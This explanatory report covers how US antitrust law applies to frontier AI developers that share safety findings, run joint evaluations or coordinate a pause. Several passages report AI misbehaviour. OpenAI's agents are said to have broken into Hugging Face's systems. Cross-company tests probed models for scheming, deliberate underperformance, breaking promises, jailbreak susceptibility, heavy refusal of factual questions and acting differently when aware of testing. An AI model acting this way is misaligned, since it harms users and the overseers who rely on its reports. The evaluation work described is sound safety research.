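# Antitrust Law and Information-Sharing Institutions in Frontier AI Safety Cooperation

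## The cooperation at issue and the antitrust rules it meets

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, forbids agreements and conduct that unreasonably suppress competition. Its classic targets are cartels, in which rival firms fix prices or divide customers, but its main prohibition covers almost any kind of agreement between competitors, including those meant to serve the public. Over the past few years, lawyers and AI researchers have asked how the law applies to companies that build powerful AI systems and want to help one another make them safe.

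These companies are the frontier developers, firms that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI sell subscriptions to competing assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), and Meta competes with them too. Because they offer similar products to the same customers, nearly any deal between two of them about how they build or release models is a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors at the same level of a market. Courts scrutinize horizontal agreements more closely than vertical ones, such as those between a manufacturer and the retailers that sell its products.

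### Three kinds of cooperation

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven possible forms of direct cooperation between developers, from swapping incident reports to building models together. These forms sort fairly well into three kinds, according to what the participants give up.

Developers that share safety findings tell each other about accidents or near misses, training methods that made their models behave better, or ways of measuring danger that proved reliable. Each developer still decides alone what to build and when to sell it.

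In a pooled evaluation, developers run a safety test together, run their own tests on each other's models, or assign the job to a common tester. They give up some privacy and some control over how others judge their products. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal evaluations on the other's publicly released models. Lending computing power for safety tests and agreeing on common technical standards are closely related forms of cooperation.

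In a coordinated pause, several developers stop or delay developing or releasing models on shared conditions, for instance when a test finds that one company's model has a dangerous ability. This limits their freedom to compete, even if they don't stop work completely. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the developers to agree on a common pace, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that by "pacing" he did not mean an end to training or technical progress (Amodei, 2026). This distinction helps less under antitrust law than one might hope, because an output restriction is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, whether by slowing down or by stopping.

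### Why rivals might cut safety work they would all rather keep

A carmaker that sells cars with bad brakes loses customers, pays damages and faces action from regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that all three pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers, and often the company that made the model, cannot easily tell how safe it is. Much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who never bought the product. At the time, there were few rules aimed at AI, and few regulators knew enough to write good ones.

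When companies are racing and being first brings a lasting advantage, each can improve its chances of winning by moving money and time from safety testing to development. That lowers its rivals' chances, so they have a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if nobody had cut safety testing, but every product is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting.

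Askell and colleagues put the problem as a game between two companies. Write *a* for a company's payoff if both keep up their safety work, *b* if it keeps up alone, *c* if it cuts alone and *d* if both cut. If the company thinks its rival will keep up with probability *p*, then keeping up is the rational choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Some invented payoffs make the trap visible.

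| The company's payoff | Rival keeps up safety work | Rival cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps up safety work | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts safety work | 4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that a company's rival keeps up its safety work, keeping up is worth 3*p* to the company and cutting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Cutting is better by one point whatever the company believes about its rival, so both cut and end up with 1, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the reward for cutting alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers or regulators punish it. Cutting is then worth only 1 + *p*, and keeping up is better if *p* exceeds one half. The choice now depends on how much the company trusts its rival, so being able to see what rivals are really doing matters too. Shared findings and pooled evaluations could therefore ease the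 race even if nobody agrees to slow down.

A price war has the same structure. Airlines that undercut one another would all earn more if they stopped, but none wants to stop first. Antitrust law exists in large part to keep them competing, because their customers benefit from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues point out that a race on safety is different because it harms the public as well as the firms. They add that companies can agree not to compete by skimping on safety and still compete on everything else. But developers that want to escape the safety race are still asking for something that broadly resembles what a cartel wants, and they have to show that its effects on other people are different.

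The pressure to race is less certain in practice than the algebra implies. The model depends on the first mover having at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be none, and in many markets later entrants do better. Real companies also choose repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

People inside the companies describe the pressure in these terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). The statement describes every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had called for a six-month pause in training in 2023. Its appeal gathered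 tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

Still, the commercial race does not make every company reckless. OpenAI halted its training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Competition can also encourage responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then took an interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in that story, and he grants in the same passage that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".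 The race probably reduces safety work at the margin, especially where the work takes time.

### How the antitrust question arose

Antitrust entered this discussion when Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research on the condition that it be good for competition and comply with antitrust law. They did not elaborate. In 2020 a larger group of researchers, writing about how developers could make their safety claims checkable, included a short appendix on the American rules. They accepted that rivals can collaborate lawfully and warned against using safety as cover for conduct that hurts consumers. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), the first long treatment, tested fourteen proposed forms of cooperation against Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of the main American prohibition. It concluded that, with careful structuring,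 they should raise no serious concerns. Developers were less sure. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, and in a September 2026 essay Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging". Six days after the essay appeared, subscribers sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

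### Proof of an agreement

The American prohibition is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which declares illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would prohibit almost any contract, since every contract restrains the people who sign it. Since 1911, the Supreme Court has therefore read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that two or more independent firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

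The agreement need not be written or even spoken, and the agreement itself is the offence. Under the Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, prosecutors do not have to show that the parties did anything to carry it out. Two developers that agreed in January to hold back their next models until June could be liable in February.

Section 1 does not reach a firm acting alone, so a developer may slow down for any reason it likes. Several developers may also each slow down after watching the others, because courts do not treat mere awareness of rivals as agreement with them. In the leading case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had all stayed out, but the customers offered little beyond that fact, and each company had its own reasons for doing so. The Supreme Court held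 that the complaint could not go forward.

Courts can infer an agreement from parallel conduct plus other evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees and demanded that they impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors complied. There was no evidence that they had talked to one another, but the Court found an agreement because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

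One of the extra facts that courts look for is conduct that would make no sense for a firm unless its rivals did the same. The argument for coordinating a pause in AI development is that pausing alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. If several developers then pause at once, a plaintiff can argue that they must have agreed to do so, because by their own account they would not have paused independently. A developer's best answer would be a reason to pause that holds whatever its rivals do, such as a failed safety test or an accident of its own.

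OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead observes that a promise only to stop competing would be unilateral. However, the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". Section 1 would apply to any such agreement.

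### Per se rule, quick look and rule of reason

Once a court finds an agreement, it must decide whether the agreement is unreasonable, and the answer depends heavily on which of three tests it applies.

The per se rule is the harshest. It makes horizontal agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output illegal without any inquiry into their effects or the reasons for them. Courts adopted the rule because experience had shown that such agreements almost always do harm, and it removes the need to prove that harm in every trial. Good intentions are not a defense. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research. A court would very likely call that price fixing and refuse to consider the research as a justification. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a federal appeals court said that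 weighing the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme would have been a legal error.

Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements to limit output as well. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that they do so because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But the Court did not apply the rule in that case, even though the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, had restricted output by limiting how many football games its members could sell to television. A sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on the rules of play, so the Court thought some agreements between them should be examined more closely. After reviewing the television limits, it struck them down. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with. Both exceptions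 matter for AI, where safety agreements are new and developers may claim that the product cannot safely exist without them. So far, though, courts have refused to accept safety as a reason for competing less.

The "quick look" is an abbreviated test for agreements that fall outside the per se list but seem plainly harmful. The court presumes harm without a detailed study of the market and goes straight to the defendant's justification. Under *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), a court may use the test when "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see the harm. The dental association in that case had restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality. The Court found the harm not obvious enough, because the restrictions might have kept out misleading advertisements, and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry.

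Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which covers most American antitrust cases. They weigh an agreement's harms and benefits to competition, with the burden of proof shifting between plaintiff and defendant.

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff bears the first burden of proof. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), several states challenged the card company's contracts with shops, which barred the shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. These were vertical agreements, between firms at different levels of a market, and everyone accepted that the rule of reason applied. According to SCOTUSblog, the parties also agreed that the plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect before the defendant has to answer. A plaintiff can do this directly, by showing higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by proving that the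 defendant has market power and that the restraint harms competition. The states showed that fees to shops had risen, but the Court held that they had to show harm in the market as a whole, because a card network serves cardholders as well as shops. They had failed to do so, and American Express won without having to justify its contracts.

*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) went through every step of the rule of reason. College athletes challenged the association's caps on what they could receive. They met their initial burden because the trial court found that the colleges had used their power as buyers to hold compensation below what competition would have produced. The defendants then had to show a justification. If they did, Hovenkamp (2021) explains, the athletes could still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would serve the same justification. The association argued that unpaid athletes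 make college sport a different product from professional sport, which gives viewers more choice. The trial court accepted this argument in part. It upheld the general limits on pay but struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, because the association could drop those and still keep college sport distinct from professional sport. The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the decision.

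Under *Alston*, defendants do not have to prove that they chose the least restrictive arrangement possible. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon, the plaintiff has to show at the last stage that the restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". This gives AI developers some room to design a joint safety project without a judge second-guessing every clause. But a worthy purpose does not exempt an agreement from Section 1. The NCAA argued that the ordinary analysis should not apply to its members because they are institutions with an important social mission and not commercial enterprises, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) rejected that argument. Under the rule of reason, the only benefits that count are benefits to competition, such as better products, more choice and lower prices.

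Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, plaintiffs usually lose at the first stage because they cannot prove that the agreement harmed anyone. The per se rule does not require that proof. An exchange of safety findings would normally fall under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff might struggle to show who paid more or got less because of it. If companies agreed to delay a release, the plaintiff could point to the agreement's own terms to show reduced output.

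### Limits that come with a legitimate project

Joint projects often need rules that would look anticompetitive on their own. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, together with the project.

The standard illustration is *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985). An appliance and furniture retailer and a building materials and tools retailer planned a building with a store for each. Each promised not to sell certain of the other's goods there. Without that promise, either might have refused to share the site, for fear of attracting customers who would then buy the same goods next door. The appeals court declined to condemn the promise per se. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm where "cooperation contributes to productivity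 through integration of efforts". The same promise covering all of Chicago, with no shared building planned, would have been plain market division.

The comparison applies quite well to pooled evaluations. A company that lets a rival test its unreleased model will want a promise that the rival won't train on the outputs, and it probably wouldn't allow the test without one, so the restriction serves the project. A promise by both companies to release nothing until the following year would be harder to defend as ancillary, since they could run the test without it. They might say the delay gives them time to fix what the test finds, but then they would need to justify the delay itself.

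### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The Justice Department can bring civil cases, and only it can prosecute crimes. It generally reserves criminal charges for per se offences such as price fixing. A company convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the fine to twice the gain or loss from the offence.

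The Federal Trade Commission brings civil cases under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition", and typically seeks an order to stop the conduct. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. Felstead stresses that a federal decision not to act does not bind them. California, for example, could sue a developer that the Justice Department had decided not to pursue.

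Private parties, including businesses and consumers, bring most antitrust suits. A winning plaintiff collects three times the actual loss, plus legal fees. In a class action, the total can be very large. If an unlawful agreement reduced the value of a subscription by one dollar a month for each of ten million subscribers, the loss after a year would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. Each participant in the agreement is liable for the entire sum and cannot make the others pay a share, so a small developer could in principle owe all the damages for a slowdown that larger ones organised.

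*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) argues that a company's lawyers may advise against a safety project that would probably survive an antitrust challenge, because defending it would be expensive and the commercial reward is small. This is plausible and fits the developers' own requests for clarity. The effect is hard to measure, however, because projects that lawyers stop leave few records, and a company that does not want to cooperate can blame antitrust. Congress has granted partial exemptions for some kinds of joint research and for sharing information about cyber threats, though it wrote neither with frontier AI in mind.

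Fear of the consequences of disclosure is much older than AI, and other industries have built institutions to overcome it. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets firms in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange warnings about security threats, often with direct competitors. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, and removes details that would identify the sender before sharing the lessons.

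## Sharing safety findings between rivals

Developers can violate Section 1 by sharing safety findings, even if they don't agree to do anything about them. A court may treat an exchange of information between competitors as evidence of a hidden agreement about something else, usually prices. It may also find that the exchange itself unreasonably restrains trade, in which case the agreement to share is the only agreement a plaintiff has to prove.

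Suppose the sales chiefs of three developers send one another their planned subscription prices every month, and all three then raise prices by five dollars. A plaintiff could argue that the messages and the matching increases prove a price-fixing agreement, which would be illegal per se. If the jury decided that each company had set its price alone, the plaintiff could still argue that seeing one another's plans had made them compete less. A court would judge that claim under the rule of reason, and the plaintiff would have to prove that the exchange harmed competition.

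### From price calls to salary surveys

*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) involved eighteen makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90 percent of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. When a firm asked what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival would answer, expecting the same favor later. The firms had not agreed to stick to any price, the requests were irregular, and prices were drifting down, but the Supreme Court still found a violation. A few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable, and buyers chose on price, so a firm that knew a rival's quote tended to match it when it might have gone lower. The opinion left lawyers unsure whether every exchange of prices was now illegal per se.

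The Court answered that question in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case against drywall makers who had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering specific customers. The Court refused to exempt the calls from antitrust law, but it upheld the reversal of the convictions, mainly because the trial judge had let the jury presume criminal intent from an effect on prices. It also said that exchanges of information are not illegal per se, since they can make a market work better. It said courts should look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that current prices are the most dangerous kind to exchange.

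In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), Exxon employee Roberta Todd alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, with 80 to 90 percent of the industry's workforce, had surveyed one another's salaries and used the results to hold pay down. She did not claim that they had agreed on what to pay. The trial judge dismissed her case, but a federal appeals court revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice. The court held that exchanging salary information could itself violate antitrust law, even without an agreement on salaries. The companies' use of a consultant to compile the data was not enough to have the case dismissed. According to the complaint, the surveys covered current pay and future salary budgets, the companies met to discuss the results, and employees never saw those results. The appeals court did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

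### What courts look at

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in a case about meat producers, explains the economics. Its central idea is "market observability", meaning how well firms can see their competitors' strategic choices. Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month is thinking of charging $18. The cut would cost it $20 million a month from existing customers, which it hopes to recover by attracting new ones. If rivals take months to respond, this may work. If they know the plan beforehand and match the price on the same day, the developer gains few customers and loses the $20 million, so it probably won't cut the price, and customers will pay more even though the firms haven't colluded.

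Market concentration matters a great deal because an exchange among four firms that supply nearly everyone reveals far more than one among four firms out of forty. Courts also ask whether the data are current, since firms can still react to them, and whether they identify a particular firm, product or customer. Forward-looking data, such as next quarter's prices, are especially dangerous because rivals can adjust before customers can choose. Public data are safer because, as the *Todd* court reasoned, employees or customers can use the same figures to bargain.

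Sharing information carries more antitrust risk for frontier developers because there are so few of them. The Justice Department also treats reliability as a risk factor, since firms act more confidently on data that a trusted third party has audited. Safety findings are of little use unless they are reliable. Auditing them should not add antitrust risk if they have no commercial content, though it would make an exchange of business plans riskier.

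The Justice Department is also concerned that a firm has less reason to invest in better methods if rivals can quickly copy them. A developer that wins customers by being safer might spend less on safety if it expected to give every method away. However, when developers share voluntarily, each can withhold what it needs to recover its costs, and a court could count the resulting safer products as a benefit to competition. The objection seems fairly weak for voluntary sharing and stronger for any scheme that required members to share everything.

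### Agri Stats and RealPage

Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of meat processors, audited the figures and sent them back as detailed reports. The participants accounted for more than 90 percent of American broiler chicken and turkey sales and more than 80 percent of pork sales, according to Economic Liberties, a campaign group that condemned the eventual settlement. The weekly reports used data between 6 and 13 days old and sometimes covered product categories with only two participating processors. They showed each processor how its prices ranked and how much more it could earn by charging the national average. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocers and restaurants.

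The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the suit. They challenged the information exchange itself, a theory that WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes as rare for the agencies to pursue. The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products the reports marked as cheap as to lower prices on products marked as expensive. After allowing for other influences, he also found that when processors stopped taking part, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Agri Stats replied that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases and compared its reports to ordinary industry benchmarking. The judge denied its request to end the case without a trial, but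 the parties settled in May 2026, so Rysman's figures were never tested at a full trial.

Under the settlement, Agri Stats must stop selling its price reports. It may still report output and costs, mostly as averages that hide individual companies, but it must offer those reports to meat buyers too. In the Justice Department's announcement, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but not with the wider market. The public comment period began in June, when the Federal Register published *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). The final judgment needs a judge's approval, but a May 18 order requires Agri Stats to follow its terms in the meantime.

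RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage reduced competition by using rival landlords' confidential data, and the company settled in November 2025. WilmerHale explains that RealPage may no longer use competitors' pricing information to generate recommendations, but can still use a landlord's own data and public information. According to ICLE, a law and economics think tank that filed comments with the antitrust agencies in 2026, the problem was RealPage's use of signed rents, discounts and expected occupancy, not of the rents landlords advertised online.

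Neither settlement is binding precedent for other companies, but both show where enforcers have drawn the line. Using a third party does not by itself make an exchange legally safe, since Agri Stats, RealPage and the consultant in *Todd* were all third parties. An intermediary reduces the risk only if it keeps rivals from seeing one another's sensitive information.

### The withdrawn safety zone

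In policy statements from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set out a "safety zone" with numerical limits for health-care providers' surveys of prices and costs. While it was in effect, the agencies would not normally challenge surveys that met its conditions. The table compares ICLE's summary of those conditions with the Agri Stats settlement.

| | Health-care safety zone | Agri Stats settlement |
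|---|---|---|
| Collector | Independent third party | Agri Stats, under a monitor |
| Age of data | More than three months | 45 days on average, and at least 90 days for production decisions |
| Minimum contributors | Five | Three, for statistics covering at least half of a segment's sales |
| Largest contributor's share | 25 percent | 70 percent, for the same statistics |
| Confidential prices | Allowed if aggregated | Banned |
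| Access for buyers | No condition | Required for most reports |

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The Department said that health care had changed and that the statements were too permissive about information sharing. In a speech the day before the Department withdrew them, Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, argued that modern algorithms can extract competitive value from data that once seemed too old or too aggregated to matter. The agencies did not replace the safety zone. Businesses outside health care had also used its numerical thresholds as a rule of thumb, so the withdrawal affected them too.

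Frontier developers would have struggled to meet the conditions in any case. Suppose five of them gave a third party their planned computing budgets of $60 billion, $50 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. The largest budget would make up 30 percent of the $200 billion total, so the survey would fail the 25 percent test. Averaging also conceals very little when few developers contribute. If there are only two, each can calculate the other's exact figure from the average and its own.

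### Six things a developer might share

The leading cases are about prices, pay and production, so applying them to safety findings takes some judgment. Felstead expects that most safety collaboration would survive the rule of reason, but he singles out projected release dates and pricing plans as risky to exchange. The ranking below applies the courts' factors to six items that a safety team might want to send to rivals, ordered from low risk to high.

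| Item | Risk | Effect of delay | Effect of aggregation | Effect of a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak technique | Low | Leaves other models exposed | Removes the useful detail | Can hide the sender |
| Signs of an attack | Low if customer data stay out | Gives the attacker time | Blurs the pattern | Can compare records privately |
| Dangerous-capability result, released model | Low to moderate | Little benefit | Little benefit | Can remove business plans |
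| Same result, unreleased model | Moderate to high | Large benefit once the model is out | Weak with few developers | Can pass on the danger alone |
| Release date | High | Removes the risk after launch | Weak with few developers | Can keep each date from rivals |
| Planned computing spend | High | Slow, because plans cover years | Helps if there are enough contributors | Can publish only a total |

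A jailbreak technique is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. A rival that receives one learns what to fix but almost nothing about the sender's business. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes what developers exchange through that industry nonprofit and includes jailbreaks among its examples. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) considers technical threat data categorically different from data about prices or output.

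Singh sees more legal risk in a ProMarket article on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies a powerful model to find flaws in their software. She argues that sharing technical data and best practices within a private group could itself violate Section 1, because it may align the members' behavior and leave outsiders with less secure products. Her point about outsiders is the more convincing one for jailbreaks, because a small developer that never hears of a technique ends up selling a less secure model than its larger rivals. Members could reduce this problem by admitting any developer able to keep the information secure, or by publishing the technique once they have fixed the vulnerability.

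Signs of an attack, such as suspicious network addresses, are nearly as safe to share. But attackers often hold ordinary customer accounts, so a careless list could reveal who buys from whom and how much they use. To avoid this, companies can share hashes, which are codes computed from a piece of text. If two companies have the same hash, they have probably seen the same text, and neither has to show it to the other. A third party can also do the matching and send back only the accounts that appear to be part of an attack.

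Suppose instead that a developer finds that its model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists such abilities among the "capabilities of concern" that members may discuss. If the model is on sale, rivals could in principle run a similar test, so they would learn little from the result about the company's plans. The antitrust risk grows if the developer also shares what it intends to do next, such as withdrawing the model from some customers or charging more for access.

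If the same result comes from an unreleased model, rivals learn that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and perhaps that a launch is near. Felstead notes that access to nonpublic models may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. But a warning may also be most useful at this stage, because other developers can check their own models before releasing them. A third party could tell all developers to test for a particular ability without saying whose model has it. There are so few developers that they might guess, but a vague suspicion is less useful to a competitor than a test report that names the model.

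A release date has much less to do with safety. A company that knows its rival will launch nothing until September can keep its own prices up until then, or delay its own launch. If several companies exchanged dates and then all launched late, a plaintiff would have good evidence of an output restriction. Developers that need to coordinate on fixing a common flaw can tell one another when the fix will be ready without sharing their launch dates. A government tester can also know every company's launch date without telling its rivals.

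Planned computing spend belongs at the top of the list of information to withhold because it reveals how much a company expects to be able to train and sell, possibly years ahead, and a rival seldom needs it to make a model safer. Delaying disclosure by three months would not help much. The Justice Department warns that information several months old can still be current where contracts renew only every six months or once a year, and data center plans may stay relevant longer. If a company has already published its budget, telling a rival the figure adds little risk.

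### The exchange about adversarial distillation

In 2026 developers had to apply these rules when responding to adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, without permission, to copy its abilities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts at it. A copier could spread its requests over many accounts at several companies, so that no single company sees enough to be sure. If the companies shared what they saw, they might recognize the requests as one operation.

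Public descriptions include little detail about the data exchanged. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank cited in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, says useful kinds would include account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. According to ICLE's summary of press reports from April, the three companies remained unsure what they could lawfully share and said clearer rules would help them cooperate more.

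Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

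The line between identifying distillation and countering it makes some legal sense. If Anthropic describes a suspicious pattern and Google closes the matching accounts on its own judgment, the two have only exchanged information. If they agree that neither will serve certain customers, they have made a joint refusal to deal, which courts sometimes condemn per se. Such an agreement would be harder to defend because some of those customers are rival developers. Just Security also discusses limiting new models to trusted users at first. This could slow copying, but it only works if several companies do it, and it might look like an output restriction.

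Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to stop distillation. It can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it also produces cheaper competitors, so a plaintiff could say that the developers were protecting their prices. Exchanging jailbreaks rarely raises that suspicion. This may be why the companies hesitated to share information about distillation, even though account indicators and hashed prompts are much like the data that firms already exchange about hackers. A 2014 agency statement and a 2015 statute support that exchange.

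It is hard to tell how much of the hesitation comes from antitrust law. Meserole speaks for an organization that developers fund, and those writing in Just Security helped develop a 2026 bill to protect such cooperation, though they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for detection data without customer names or business plans. But enforcers have not committed themselves. That same month, a top American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

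## Joint evaluations, shared access and common standards

A joint evaluation requires more of competitors than a warning does, because one company has to let another examine its product. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025 with models already on sale, and both published their findings in August.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's researchers reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build the models into their own software.

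In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were very good at keeping hidden instructions secret, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer as many as 70 percent of factual questions when they had no web access. The two OpenAI models refused far less often but gave more false answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying or deliberately underperforming, by running each model 100 times in each of 13 artificial situations. In one, a model could get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and the researchers checked whether it broke the promise. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models differed very little overall.

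Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because it had designed almost all the scheming tests to trip up its own smaller models and knew its own systems better than Anthropic's. Some models' outputs also included remarks that they were probably being tested, so the models may have behaved differently outside a test. A few of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered less familiar areas, but its findings mostly confirmed weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, which is useful but less valuable than discovering an unknown danger.

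The antitrust risk was low because either company could have learned much of what the tests showed as a customer of the other, and publication gave buyers the same results. Testing unreleased models would have raised harder questions. Felstead suggests the companies may have left them out for fear of regulators, but he cites no statement from either company, and they may just have wanted to protect trade secrets. Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, although Briefly reports that both companies called the dispute unrelated to the tests.

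OpenAI does let some outsiders test models before release. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving evaluators early versions, some with fewer safeguards. Those evaluators don't sell competing models, so their access fits either explanation.

There is little public evidence of another mutual test. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a new agreement, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026. Participants in a fellowship program at Anthropic worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. But OpenAI, Google and xAI did not test Anthropic's models in return.

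### Three developers and one test

Suppose three developers that together account for 75 percent of AI assistant sales agree to test one another's next models, before release, for the ability to help make biological weapons. Each lends two people to a joint team. The team gives each developer a full report on its own model and tells the other two only which dangerous behavior to look for in their own models. Each developer still decides alone whether and when to release its model.

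A court would probably apply the rule of reason, so a plaintiff would first have to show harm to competition. The 75 percent share would help prove market power. The plaintiff might then argue that companies sharing one test have less reason to invent a better one and can no longer win customers by testing more thoroughly than the others. This theory is reasonable but would be hard to prove if prices, release dates and spending on safety research stayed much the same.

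The developers would answer that the joint test makes their products better. Felstead points out that testing across companies can expose blind spots that only one of them has. Suppose each developer's own tests catch 60 of every 100 serious faults, and the faults one team misses are no harder than average for the others to find. One team would miss 40 faults, while three teams together would miss about 6 (100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real teams think alike to some extent, so the gain would be smaller.

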